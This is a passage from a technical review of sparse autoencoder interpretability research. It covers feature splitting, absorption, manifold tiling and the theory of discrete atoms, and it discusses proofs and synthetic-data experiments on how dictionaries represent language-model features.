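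This doesn't contradict the results on splitting, because the theorem's incoherence condition excludes tiled dictionaries. Neighbouring tiles among 32 on a circle have a cosine of 0.98. The theorem also assumes that the right k latents exist, and the L1 result gives a reason why training might move away from a dictionary that contains them. Real dictionaries violate the incoherence condition too. In an autoencoder for the language model Mistral-7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents linked by cosines of at least 0.5, which is too high for any k above 1. These clusters typically had about 1.7 latents for each dimension needed to explain 80 per cent of their variance. This is some redundancy, but far less than one-latent tiling would produce in high dimensions.

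A trained encoder could miss the compact solution even if the dictionary contained it. The proof uses orthogonal matching pursuit to choose strengths, which picks the best-matching direction, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder, refitting all the strengths at each step. A standard encoder computes every strength at once, with one matrix multiplication and a threshold. When several features are active, interference from one can activate the wrong latent for another, and the encoder has no second step to correct the error.

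The proof also allows negative strengths, which ReLU and TopK latents can't have. With non-negative strengths, a circle centred on the origin needs at least three directions in its plane, and some pair of them has a cosine of at least 0.5 in absolute value. That exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3 for a plane, so the theorem doesn't cover this case, which is one of the simplest.

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways capture can fail. In shattering, different regions of the manifold activate nearly separate sets of latents. In dilution, the sets overlap heavily, but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. The autoencoders they trained on a language model mostly showed dilution, which neither the covering bound nor the capture theorem predicts.

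### Hierarchies of discrete features

Splitting can also happen when the network contains no manifolds. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any local optimum of the loss with an L1 penalty must satisfy, assuming non-negative strengths and an ideal encoder.

For two latents, A and B, whose directions are separated by an angle θ, the condition requires −cos θ to fall within the range of values that (b − m)/m takes on inputs where A is off. Here b is B's strength on a given input and m is B's average strength over all inputs.

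When A and B are independent and rare, B is sometimes off while A is off, which gives −1, and sometimes strongly active, which gives a value above 1. The range then covers every possible cosine, so the two latents can coexist at any angle. But if A is "dog" and B is "labrador", B is off whenever A is off, so the only value is −1 and cos θ must equal 1. The two latents would have to point in the same direction, so an optimal dictionary can't contain both as separate latents, whatever the network does.

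The autoencoder can satisfy the condition by dropping "dog" and using one latent per breed, which is splitting. It can also keep a "dog" latent that doesn't activate on labradors, which is absorption. In both cases the latents become mutually exclusive. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting where one category is "none of the others".

Dorrell's condition goes further than the proof by Chanin and colleagues that absorption lowers the loss. Shi and colleagues point out that this proof doesn't show that the best dictionary absorbs. Dorrell's condition excludes the faithful pair from every local optimum, whatever the angle between the two directions, but only if the encoder is ideal.

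Dorrell checked the condition on a standard autoencoder for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used in training, but did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that it was active wherever a latent for a point of grammar was. The result on the training text fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the autoencoder had reached an optimum, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The result does mean that we can't use the lack of a general "dog" latent as evidence that a network has no general concept of a dog.

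TopK autoencoders face a similar pressure for a different reason. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce splitting, includes a lemma that both L1 and TopK favour splitting and absorption over separate latents for parent and child when reconstruction is equally good. Under TopK, using one latent for parent and child together frees another of the k active latents to reconstruct something else.

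### Splitting without limit

Dorrell also asks whether splitting would ever stop. As on the circle, one latent that points straight at an input gives a lower loss than two that combine to reconstruct it. So with unlimited width, the optimal dictionary can have one latent for every ray of data, where a ray is a line outwards from the decoder's constant offset. Points within a distance λ of the offset need no latent.

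How long splitting lasts depends on how many rays the data contain. Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on data shaped like a cross, and only four latents became active, one per arm. A single feature that varies only in strength needs at most two latents, pointing in opposite directions. But two discrete features that are active together, each with its own varying strength, produce a different ray for every ratio of their strengths. Their sum can therefore be split indefinitely, even though each feature is only one-dimensional. Language-model activations combine many features, so nearly every input should lie on its own ray.

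Dorrell cites an argument by Till (2024) that a sufficiently wide autoencoder should represent combinations of features in place of the features themselves. At ordinary widths, latents for combinations compete with latents for rare features. Suppose three features are at right angles, each with strength 1, and two latents already represent the first two. A third latent could represent either the third feature or the combination of the first two. With λ = 0.1, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.059 each time the pair occurs, because one strength of 1.41 replaces two strengths of 1. A latent for the third feature lowers the loss by 0.9 each time that feature occurs. The latent for the combination therefore lowers the average loss more if the pair occurs more than about 15 times as often as the third feature.

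That threshold is easy to pass. Two independent features that each occur on a tenth of inputs occur together on one input in a hundred. A latent for the pair would then be worth more than a latent for any feature rarer than about one in 1,500. Widening the autoencoder could therefore add many latents for common pairs before it added latents for the rare features that the discrete reading predicts.

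A strict limit on the number of active latents can favour latents that mix features, even without a penalty on activation strength. If two features are present but only one latent can be active, a latent for the mixture can reproduce both, while a latent for one feature leaves the other out. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compares trained autoencoders with one built by hand from the true features of a toy model. When the limit was below the number of features usually present, the trained autoencoders had lower reconstruction error, although their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. Lower reconstruction error therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has found better features.

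### A thousand random latents against two good ones

Shi and colleagues describe a case in which the objective favours splitting although the data contain neither a hierarchy nor combinations. The case comes from an appendix to *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), by Makelov and colleagues. The data form two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, drawn in equal numbers from two standard Gaussian distributions. The natural description has two latents, one pointing at the centre of each cloud.

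Makelov and colleagues compared the best loss of such a dictionary with that of 1,000 latents built by a random procedure. They estimated both losses for unlimited data, so the larger dictionary couldn't get a lower loss by memorising a sample. It still had the lower loss at every penalty weight they tried up to about 7. An autoencoder trained with only two latents reliably came close to the natural solution for weights between 1 and 3, but that solution no longer had the lowest loss once more latents were available.

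The likely cause is the scatter within each cloud. Its average squared length is 100, and any two latents leave at least 98 of that unexplained, so a large dictionary can lower its loss by reconstructing random scatter. The extra latents can be said to describe continuous variation in 100 dimensions, but that variation is noise and represents no concept. An autoencoder can therefore keep adding latents for meaningless continuous variation, so splitting does not prove that there is a meaningful manifold.

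The same paper reports a related pattern in GPT-2 small. The researchers used prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply the other name. An attribute with only two values, concerning the position of the names, was spread over at least ten latents, which were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts with no evident theme. Two values don't form a curve for the latents to divide up, and the latents don't look like finer concepts either. Shi and colleagues know of no study that establishes different roles for them.

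### From the best dictionary to a trained one

Most of these proofs describe an ideal encoder or an optimal dictionary, and training may produce something else. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on synthetic data in which some features systematically occurred together. The exact optimum for two nested features is known to merge them, but none of the 200 autoencoders merged features, and none recovered the full set. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly using latents that had a typical cosine of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true feature. The latents' activity was about ten times as dense as that of the true features. The runs covered only 10 of the 165 planned settings, so the results may differ in other settings.

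Only the covering bound limits every dictionary, trained or not. Where it applies, splitting shows that a feature spans more dimensions than the latents available to it, but not whether those dimensions form a curved manifold or a flat plane. Otherwise, splitting alone is compatible with continuous manifolds, a vast set of discrete features, or a network that has only a few simple features.

Loosening the sparsity limit can narrow down why a family of latents splits. If the family keeps splitting when many more latents may be active than it has dimensions, the covering bound can't be the reason. Splits that disappear at the looser limit are harder to interpret, because a TopK autoencoder that can activate more latents also gains less from absorption and mixtures. Those splits could have come from a manifold, a hierarchy or a common combination.

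## The theory that representations are built from discrete atoms

Dorrell derives splitting from the training objective and assumes nothing about what the network contains. Peng and colleagues work in the other direction. They assume that the network has a fixed list of atoms, and they calculate which of these atoms dictionaries of different widths would find. (A separate theory, in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025), also calls its basic units atoms but defines them differently.)

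### The postulate

Peng and colleagues start from the weighted sum of directions in the linear representation hypothesis, which they write as

f(x) = A z(x)

Here f(x) is the activation on input x, A holds the M atom directions, each of length 1, and z(x) lists their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K are above zero.

It must also be possible to work out the strengths from f(x) alone. A condition on the directions ensures this. For some constant γ above zero,

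‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2K non-zero entries

Under this condition, every activation has only one description in terms of K or fewer atoms. If two different lists of K strengths gave the same activation, their difference would have at most 2K non-zero entries and A would map it to zero, which the condition rules out. The condition also makes any 2K directions linearly independent, so K can't exceed half the number of dimensions. One model Peng and colleagues studied has 3,072 dimensions, which allows at most 1,536 atoms per input.

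The equation has no error term. Real activations may contain noise or dense quantities that aren't sums of a few atoms, but the theorems assume that they don't.

### Why the atoms would be unique

A second dictionary might also describe every activation exactly and satisfy the same kind of condition, using at most K′ of its M′ directions at once. Peng and colleagues prove that K′ can't be smaller than K. If M′ = M and K′ = K, the two dictionaries are the same except for the order of their directions. If M′ is smaller than M, K′ must be at least 2K. If the original dictionary has a million atoms and K = 20, a dictionary with even one fewer direction would need at least 40 active features for some input.

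The proof relies on inputs varied enough that the combinations of any K atoms fill a K-dimensional space. The rival set has a finite number of groups of K′ directions to describe these combinations. A finite number of smaller subspaces can't cover the whole space, so one of these groups must span all of it, which requires K′ ≥ K. When K′ = K, each group of K atoms spans the same space as one group of K rival directions. Two groups of atoms that share only "tennis" overlap in a single line. The matching rival groups must overlap in the same line, so the rival set also has a direction for tennis.

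To rule out a smaller rival, the proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to write it. Any K atoms fit within one group of K′ rival directions, so together they link to at most K′ directions. If K′ is below 2K, every atom can be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least M directions and can't be smaller. This argument extends Hall's marriage theorem, which states when everyone in one group can find a different partner in another.

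Inputs count as "varied" only if, for every group of K atoms, some inputs use only those atoms, at strengths that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains. When K is above 1, no finite set of texts can meet this requirement, because each text lies on a single line through the origin. The theorem is therefore about an unlimited range of possible inputs. With 131,072 atoms and K = 128, there would be about 10^439 groups to cover. The requirement fails wherever one atom implies another. If "labrador" implies "dog", for example, no input can use a group that includes "labrador" but not "dog". The uniqueness theorem therefore doesn't apply to hierarchies.

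The theorem also compares the atoms only with other lists of fixed directions, so it doesn't cover a description of the months as an angle on a circle. It excludes dictionaries that tile the circle too, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, which violates the condition when K is 2 or more. The theorem therefore shows that atoms would be unique if they existed, but leaves open whether a description with curves would be better. Peng and colleagues accept that it doesn't prove that atoms exist, and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the hypothesis.

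### What a dictionary finds when it is too small

Real dictionaries are probably much narrower than the list of atoms. The recovery principle describes what they should learn. With p_i again standing for frequency, now of atom i, let T(N) be the sum of the frequencies of all atoms beyond the N most common. A dictionary with N latents, K of them active at once, recovers atom i if

p_i ≥ C·T(N)

An atom is recovered when one latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant C doesn't depend on N or M. As the dictionary gets wider, T(N) falls and the principle covers more atoms, starting with the most common. Latents for common atoms should therefore persist at every larger width.

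Peng and colleagues assume that the dictionary's loss is within a constant factor of the best possible, and that every input contains exactly K atoms. They also assume that no atom always appears with the same other atom, and that the strengths of the active atoms take every combination of values between 0 and 1 with reasonable probability.

The proof begins with a dictionary of the N most common atoms. Its loss is at most K·T(N), so the trained dictionary can't do much worse and must reconstruct most combinations of common atoms well.

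The proof next shows that a single group of K latents handles each of these combinations. Different latents could cover different parts of the space that the K atoms span, which would be tiling. The proof rules this out by requiring the trained dictionary to satisfy the condition with γ as well. Similar activations must then have similar strengths, so a latent that is clearly active at one point stays active in a small ball around it. The proof moves to smaller and smaller balls, adding one latent each time, until the same K latents are active throughout a ball. These latents must span nearly the same space as the atoms to reconstruct the whole ball.

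Intersecting the groups then identifies individual atoms. For example, the well-reconstructed groups that contain "tennis" share only that atom, so the matching groups of latents share only one latent, which must point in the direction of the "tennis" atom.

This argument assumes a dictionary that can't tile, so it doesn't show that training will avoid tiling. A trained autoencoder with 32 latents around a circle would violate the assumption, and the recovery principle wouldn't apply to it.

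The guarantee also covers few atoms. If frequencies fall as i^(−s) with s above 1, the number of atoms covered grows as N^(1−1/s), where N is the number of latents. Up to a constant, 131,072 latents would cover about 50 atoms for s = 1.5 and about 7 for s = 1.2. Doubling the width adds only 26 per cent when s = 1.5. There is no such guarantee for s of 1 or less.

Even these figures are too generous, because substituting K = 8 into the proof gives a constant C above 10^190. For the theorem to guarantee recovery of even one atom, all atoms beyond the N most common would need a combined frequency below 10^−190. No realistic list meets this condition unless the dictionary has room for every atom. The theorem therefore supports the claim that common atoms come first, but gives no usable estimate of how many a real dictionary contains. Peng and colleagues regard the bound as loose, and their simulated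 dictionaries recovered far more atoms than it guarantees.

### Splitting as mixtures of atoms

Peng and colleagues explain splitting with latents that mix several atoms, which they call molecules. Their example is a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". Every input is either a dog or a cat, so it contains "pet" and one of the other two. If the directions are at right angles and all strengths are 1, the best latents depend on how many the dictionary can spare for this family:

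| Latents for the family | What they represent | Is one latent active on all pets? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet, with half as much dog and half as much cat | Yes | 25% |
| 2 | Pet plus dog; pet plus cat | No | 0 |
| 3 | Pet; dog; cat | Yes | 0 |

The general latent disappears when the family has two latents and returns when the family has three. Peng and colleagues call this mesoscale feature splitting because it happens only at intermediate widths.

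In the example, two latents already give zero error with only one active per input, so a third latent would bring the parent back only if the strengths of the features vary. Suppose the strengths of "pet" and "cat" are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A latent for "pet plus cat" has a fixed ratio of the two, so using it alone leaves an eighth of the squared length unexplained. Separate latents for "pet" and "cat" leave nothing unexplained, but both have to be active at once. If only one latent could be active per input, a latent that responded to every pet would keep the dog and cat latents from being active, and the parent couldn't return at any width.

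Splitting can therefore result from too few latents or from too low a limit on how many can be active at once. If researchers raise both together and the parent latent returns, they can't tell which change was responsible.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, had already studied the one-latent stage. They trained a single latent on two orthogonal features, the second of which occurred only when the first did, and then only a fifth of the time. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the rarer feature as of the common one. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove the mixture, because the mixed latent was active no more often than a pure one would have been. They expect wider dictionaries to have less mixing but more absorption, and so cleaner latents with more gaps, whereas Peng and colleagues expect the gaps to close eventually.

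Peng and colleagues looked for mixtures in real dictionaries by writing latents from small dictionaries as sums of latents from a dictionary with 131,072 latents. In a dictionary with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to the word "transform" and to questions about the Transformers films. Its largest components were latents for the word itself, the film franchise, change in general, electrical transformers and geometric transformations. The full sum had 17 terms, so it was less tidy than the pet example. In a dictionary with 2,048 latents, a latent for words starting with "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the "ab" latent from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 times the latent for "a".

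These sums treat the latents of the largest dictionary as atoms. But a coarse tile on a circle is also roughly the sum of the finer tiles it covers, so the same calculation would appear to show mixtures even on a continuous manifold.

The mixture account also explains clusters of similar latents differently. In a dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, the latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio lay close to the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. Peng and colleagues suggest that all three contain the same San Francisco atom, and that the dictionary allowed too few active latents to represent it separately. With enough latents and a higher limit on how many can be active, the latents for specific places should become less similar.

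### When a parent can return

A second version of the recovery principle covers hierarchies. The atoms come in families of one parent and two children, and each active family contributes its parent and exactly one child. If a family is common enough, it gets three latents, one for each atom, and each latent is active on nearly the same inputs as its atom. The proof again uses intersections. If "pet" is the parent and "cat" is one of its children, the groups that contain "cat" all share both atoms, while the groups that contain "pet" share only "pet". The matching groups of latents therefore share two latents in the first case and one in the second, and the latent shared only in the first case is the one for "cat".

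The theorem determines when these latents are active, but not their directions. If "pet" has strength 0.6 and "cat" has strength 0.4, a "pet" latent at strength 1.0 and a "cat minus pet" latent at strength 0.4 give the same sum. Both pairs of latents are active on the same inputs, so the theorem is consistent with either.

By contrast, moving part of the parent into the child's latent can lead to absorption if "pet" and "cat" always have equal strength. Peng and colleagues avoid this by assuming that a child is sometimes much stronger than its parent. The parent's latent would then need a negative strength on some inputs, which the dictionary doesn't allow. The assumption is plausible for topics, which a text can discuss to varying degrees, but harder to justify for a property such as starting with S, which a word either has or lacks.

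This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a parent and its child, but the two theories penalise activity differently. Dorrell assumes an L1 penalty, under which every active latent adds to the loss. In Peng and colleagues' theory, active latents add nothing to the loss as long as there are no more than K. A parent might therefore return in a TopK dictionary, the kind Peng and colleagues trained, but never in one with an L1 penalty. Their theorems also don't cover Dorrell's result for unlimited width, one latent for each ray of data, because so many linearly dependent directions would violate the condition involving γ.

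### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from their theorems:

- Many latents in a narrow dictionary have a match in every wider dictionary trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data share many latents, mainly for atoms that are common in both datasets.
- In some hierarchies, a sufficiently wide dictionary has latents for both the parent and its children, even if the parent was missing at an intermediate width.

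*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a paper on the same theory at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds the prediction that dictionaries trained on different models should share features. Peng and colleagues report evidence for all of these predictions in two large models that turn texts into vectors.

The theory would be hard to refute with these tests. The predictions concern "many" latents and "some" hierarchies, and a parent that hasn't returned could always return at a greater width. A poor match between dictionaries could also mean that k was wrong, since nobody knows K for a real model.

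The tests provide stronger evidence against arbitrary latents than against manifolds. Latents could also persist through subspace capture, and two datasets that cover the same manifold in the same uneven way could produce similar tiles. The return of a parent latent is more specific evidence for atoms, because finer tiling doesn't explain why a broad latent would reappear. But if k increases with width, the parent may return only because more latents can be active.

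### How atoms could produce a curve

Peng and colleagues argue that atoms can produce curved arrangements in activations even if their directions are unrelated, provided that their strengths are correlated. Such curves would otherwise seem to count against a theory of separate directions.

Suppose a model has twelve atoms, one for each month, all at right angles to each other. In the middle of January, only the January atom is active, with strength 1. It then weakens as the February atom strengthens, and both have strength 0.5 where the months meet. Over a year, the activation follows a closed loop with twelve corners. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, and in the first two of these the loop looks like a regular twelve-sided ring. These two directions contain only 27 per cent of the variation, because the loop bends through eleven dimensions. The ring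 appears because neighbouring atoms are active at the same time, even though the model has no circular feature.

Peng and colleagues tried something similar with a real dictionary. For 366 dates such as "February 29", they recorded the strengths of twelve month-related latents, ignoring the latents' directions. Principal component analysis of these strengths recovered a curved structure like the one in the full representations. The same analysis worked with eight colour latents and 374 strong colours written as hex codes. Peng and colleagues chose the latents and filtered the colours after exploring the data, so the results show that such sets of latents exist, but not how common they are.

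Twelve latents tiling a real circle would give the same picture. Each would activate most strongly in its own part of the year and overlap with its neighbours, so their activations would trace out the circle. The demonstration shows that curves are compatible with atoms, but its latents could equally be pieces of a manifold.

The reply also conflicts with an assumption of the recovery principle. Peng and colleagues' proof that a dictionary finds the atoms requires the strengths to take every combination of values, but the correlations that would build many manifolds rule some combinations out. In the month example, the strengths of January and February always add up to 1, so they lie on a line across the square of possible values. If the overall intensity also varied, two overlapping atoms could fill the square, but with three, a date and an intensity would still give only a surface inside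 a cube.

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives the curved arrangement of word representations from how often the words occur near one another in text. If January appears near February more often than near July, and the other months follow the same pattern, their representations can form a ring. A ring through the twelve month words is therefore weak evidence that the model represents anything between the months.

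In some cases, both descriptions may be correct. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a language model decides where to break a line, notes that discrete features and their interactions are sometimes equivalent to a manifold and its transformations. The feature description has more pieces, which the paper treats as a drawback for interpretation. If both descriptions predict the same behaviour, no experiment on the model can decide between them, and the choice depends on which is simpler.

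### Telling atoms from tiles

Widening the dictionary can help to separate the two readings when their predictions differ. Twelve month atoms should remain twelve, whereas latents that tile a circle should multiply and become more alike. The cosine between neighbours on the circle is 0.87 with twelve latents and 0.97 with 24. Repeated training runs could also help, because atoms should appear in the same places every time, while tiles on an evenly covered circle could settle at any rotation. Uneven data might still hold the tiles in place, for example if some dates are much more common than others.

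A more direct test is to look at what lies between the supposed atoms, as Chris Olah proposed for the days of the week. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran such tests in *Spokes, not a Ring*, on the ring of weekdays in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They drew a smooth curve through the average activations of the seven days and looked for meaningful values along it.

The time of day shifted activations along the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted activations about as much as the time of day did. The researchers then changed activations directly, using sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change at right angles to the ring, in a direction associated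 with early and late times, shifted the prediction by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

Later layers also responded in steps. When Gupta and colleagues moved an activation steadily around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays. The response was smoother when they intervened at layer 28, close to the output. Earlier researchers had also seen smooth changes when they intervened at that layer. Gupta and colleagues therefore consider those changes weak evidence for a continuous representation.

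The weekday result favours discrete values, but it doesn't fully match a sum of atoms. If the model represented "Monday or Tuesday" by adding two atoms at half strength, the activation should fall between the two days' directions. Gupta and colleagues found that activations for uncertain sentences stayed close to one day's direction but were weaker. The model seems to represent one day with less confidence instead of combining both.

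Weekdays are also an easy case for the discrete reading. Bhalla and colleagues studied colour and temperature, which have real intermediate values. When they moved activations along curves for these quantities, the model's descriptions changed smoothly and predictably. Gupta and colleagues leave continuously varying concepts such as colour for future work. Repeating their early-layer test on colours would show whether the steps are specific to concepts with a short list of names.

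## Experiments on synthetic data whose structure is known

Gupta and colleagues had to use Llama's responses to infer what lies between two weekdays, because nobody knows in advance how Llama represents a week. With synthetic data, researchers choose the structure and can check whether an autoencoder finds it.

### Forty-eight manifolds in one space

Bhalla and colleagues built data from 48 manifolds: six versions each of circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets rolled into a spiral), helices, flat discs and line segments. They placed each manifold in a randomly oriented subspace of one to four dimensions within a 128-dimensional space, and scaled the manifolds to the same typical size so that none would dominate the loss. Each data point is the sum of four points from different manifolds, picked at random, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK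 autoencoders with 512 latents and k between 3 and 25 on two million of these data points.

These autoencoders have enough latents to capture every manifold. The 48 subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, so capturing the subspaces with two latents per dimension would take 252 latents, about half of those available.

On a circle, capture and its two alternatives, shattering and dilution, would look like this:

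- In capture, the same few latents represent every point. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by the company behind the research, compares them to a coordinate system.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own arc, and its neighbour takes over where the arc ends.
- In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually around the circle. The total number of latents is much larger than the number of dimensions, often by a factor of ten.

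Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. To measure capture of a manifold with r dimensions, the researchers selected the r latents whose directions fitted it best and calculated how much of its variance those latents alone reconstructed. This score was highest near k = 4, which allows one active latent for each manifold present. At higher k, many redundant latents were active at each point and became less specific.

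At lower k, latents responded to several unrelated manifolds. Bhalla and colleagues call this shattering too, but it doesn't match the arcs in their definition. With k = 3 and four manifolds present, either some latent responds to more than one manifold or a manifold is left out. The result looks more like the mixed latents in *Sparse but Wrong*, where the limit on active latents was also below the number of features present.

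The best level for capture may not be k = 4. The only smaller value tested was 3. The four manifolds in a data point have 10.5 dimensions between them on average, so reconstructing them exactly by capture takes about ten or eleven active latents. The score could also miss capture at higher values of k, where exact capture becomes possible, because it treats a direction and its opposite as interchangeable when selecting latents, although a latent's strength can't be negative. For example, two opposite pairs of latents capture a circle perfectly, but the score would select only one latent from each pair and give the result 0.5 out of 1.

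The experiment also measures how many latents represent a manifold, but it counts only latents active on at least a tenth of the manifold's points. If more than ten latents covered equal, non-overlapping parts of a circle, none would be counted. The autoencoder's width stayed at 512 throughout, so the experiment shows how the sparsity level changes the form of a representation, but not whether splitting would continue in a wider autoencoder.

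### Grouping latents by when they are active

In a real network, nobody knows which latents belong to the same manifold. Their directions may not reveal it, since latents that capture a subspace can be at right angles to one another, and so can distant tiles. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which latents are active together, using the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. The method has five steps:

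1. Run the autoencoder on many inputs. For each input, set s_i to +1 if latent i is active and to −1 if it isn't.
2. Describe the resulting patterns with the probability model p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i), where the first sum runs over all pairs of latents. The number h_i reflects how often latent i is active overall. The coupling J_ij is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other.
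3. Find the values of J and h that best predict each latent's state from the states of all the others. In the model, the probability that latent i is active, given the others, is 1/(1 + exp(−2(h_i + Σ_j J_ij s_j))). Fitting these predictions avoids a sum over all 2^512 possible patterns. A penalty keeps weak couplings at zero.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to find groups of latents with strong couplings, whether positive or negative.
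5. Apply principal component analysis to the strengths in each group. If a few components hold most of the variation, the group may represent a low-dimensional manifold.

Couplings are more informative than correlations because they measure direct dependence. Suppose latent A is often active with B, and B with C. A and C will be correlated even if nothing links them except B, but the model can fit that correlation with a coupling of zero between A and C.

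The signs of the couplings should indicate the form of the representation. Bhalla and colleagues average the signs over all pairs in a group. They expect an average near +1 for capture, near −1 for shattering, and between the two for dilution.

On the synthetic data, the groups matched the planted manifolds, and reconstructions from individual groups reproduced the shapes of all eight manifold types. The groups were clearest for k between about 8 and 16, which is well above the supposed optimum for capture but includes the ten or eleven active latents required for exact capture. At lower k, the groups blurred because latents were shared between manifolds, and at higher k, the groups fragmented.

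The test was easier than the real task because the researchers picked the manifolds in each data point independently, whereas topics in real text often occur together. The data also contained no families of discrete features, so the experiment can't show how often the method would mistake such a family for a manifold.

The signs can also be misleading. When two opposite pairs of latents capture the circle, the four latents form six pairs in all. The latents in the two opposite pairs are never active together, but those in the other four pairs often are, so the average should be about 1/3. The method would not classify this as capture unless the cutoff were low. The discrete family of "pet", "dog" and "cat" should give the same average, because "pet" is active with each of the others, while "dog" and "cat" are never active together.

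### Dimension and curvature varied separately

Zaher and colleagues investigated which properties of a manifold make it hard to reconstruct. In a language model, the layers whose activations have more dimensions also tend to be more curved, so the two effects are hard to separate. The researchers therefore generated 150 manifolds with the formula

x(z) = Uz + (a/√m) Σ_j v_j cos(w_j·z + φ_j)

where z is a list of d numbers between −1 and 1. The first term lays these numbers out as a flat d-dimensional sheet in a space of 128 dimensions. The second term adds m = 256 random waves that bend the sheet, and a controls how strongly. The researchers chose d between 4 and 16 and, independently, a between about 0.3 and 5. They set a to zero for 13 manifolds, which stayed exactly flat.

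They trained a separate TopK autoencoder with k = 32 on each manifold at each of five widths, from 256 to 4,096 latents. For each manifold, they calculated how fast the error fell as width increased and how much error remained at the largest width.

Their main analysis leaves out manifolds with six dimensions or fewer. A small patch of a d-dimensional sheet extends in d directions and can bend into up to d(d+1)/2 more. For d = 6 this makes 27, so 32 active latents can cover both. For d = 7 it makes 35, which is over the limit. That left 113 curved manifolds. The table gives the share of the variation between them (R²) that each property accounts for:

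| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast error falls with width | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error left at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

A rough calculation suggests why dimension and curvature have different effects. Suppose the latents divide a d-dimensional sheet into nearly flat patches of radius r. The number of latents needed, n, then grows as r^(−d). Within a patch, the sheet departs from a flat approximation by about its curvature times r², so the squared error scales as curvature² · r⁴, or curvature² · n^(−4/d). Only the dimension affects the exponent, while curvature multiplies the error by the same factor at every width. By this formula, going from 256 to 4,096 latents would reduce the error to a quarter for d = 8 and to half for d = 16.

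The flat manifolds had errors of less than 0.002 per cent of the squared length. They have at most 16 dimensions, so 32 active latents are enough for subspace capture. Even the most gently curved manifolds had errors of 0.06 to 0.4 per cent, at least 30 times as much. As the proofs about splitting suggest, the number of dimensions alone doesn't make a manifold hard to reconstruct if k is large enough. Curvature matters because it makes a manifold extend into more dimensions than k.

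Zaher and colleagues argue that when k is this small, curvature leaves an error that no number of latents could remove. This seems too strong for data without noise, since a dictionary of unlimited width could have one latent for every ray of data and, with an ideal encoder, leave no error. The error probably remains because it falls very slowly as latents are added, or because the encoder can't select the right latents. The researchers treat the error at 4,096 latents only as a proxy for the true minimum.

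The experiment measured only error, so it doesn't establish that the latents tiled the curved manifolds. Each autoencoder also had up to 4,096 latents to represent a single manifold, whereas one trained on a real network's activations would need some of its latents for rarer features.

### A task with few features

If a network has a limited number of features, the number that autoencoders find should stop rising at some autoencoder width. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare a count that keeps rising to the measured length of a coastline, which grows as the ruler gets shorter. They trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks, each of which involves determining whether the number of ones among four binary digits is odd or even. They then trained autoencoders with between 32 and 1,024 latents on the activations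 of the hidden neurons, using an L1 penalty with weights from 0.01 to 10.

They didn't simply count latents. Let p_i be latent i's share of the total activity over all inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four equally active latents give F = 4. If one accounts for 97 per cent of the activity and the other three for 1 per cent each, F is about 1.2.

F levelled off as the autoencoders got wider when the penalty weight was 0.1 or more, but with a weight of 0.01 it was still growing at the largest width. The largest weight, 10, suppressed features altogether. Bereska and colleagues interpret the growth under the weak penalty as splitting, in which the autoencoder divides single features into spurious finer ones.

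F could also have grown without any latent becoming more specific. It rises whenever activity spreads over more latents, and a weak penalty lets an autoencoder use many latents at once for the same input. Conversely, splitting hardly changes F when the new latents are rarely active.

The level that F reached is hard to check as well. The tasks involve twelve digits and three answers, but nobody knows how many features the trained networks use to get from the digits to the answers. Shi and colleagues make a related point about latents that merge several features. If a model itself merges two features of the data, a dictionary that does the same describes the model correctly, even though it doesn't match the list of features that generated the data.

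Anyone applying this method to a language model would also have to decide which penalty is adequate. Choosing one because the count levels off would assume that the network has a limited number of features, which is part of what the method is meant to test.

### Planted atoms

Researchers can't be certain which features a trained network contains, but they can construct artificial activations from features they choose. Peng and colleagues did this to test their recovery principle. Each activation had 512 dimensions and was the sum of eight features (atoms), each scaled by a random strength between 0 and 1. One dataset had 4,096 unrelated atoms. Another had 3,072 atoms in 1,024 families, each with a parent and two children, and a child was active only when its parent was. The atom or family of rank i had a sampling weight proportional to i^(−s), with s between 0.8 and 2.4.

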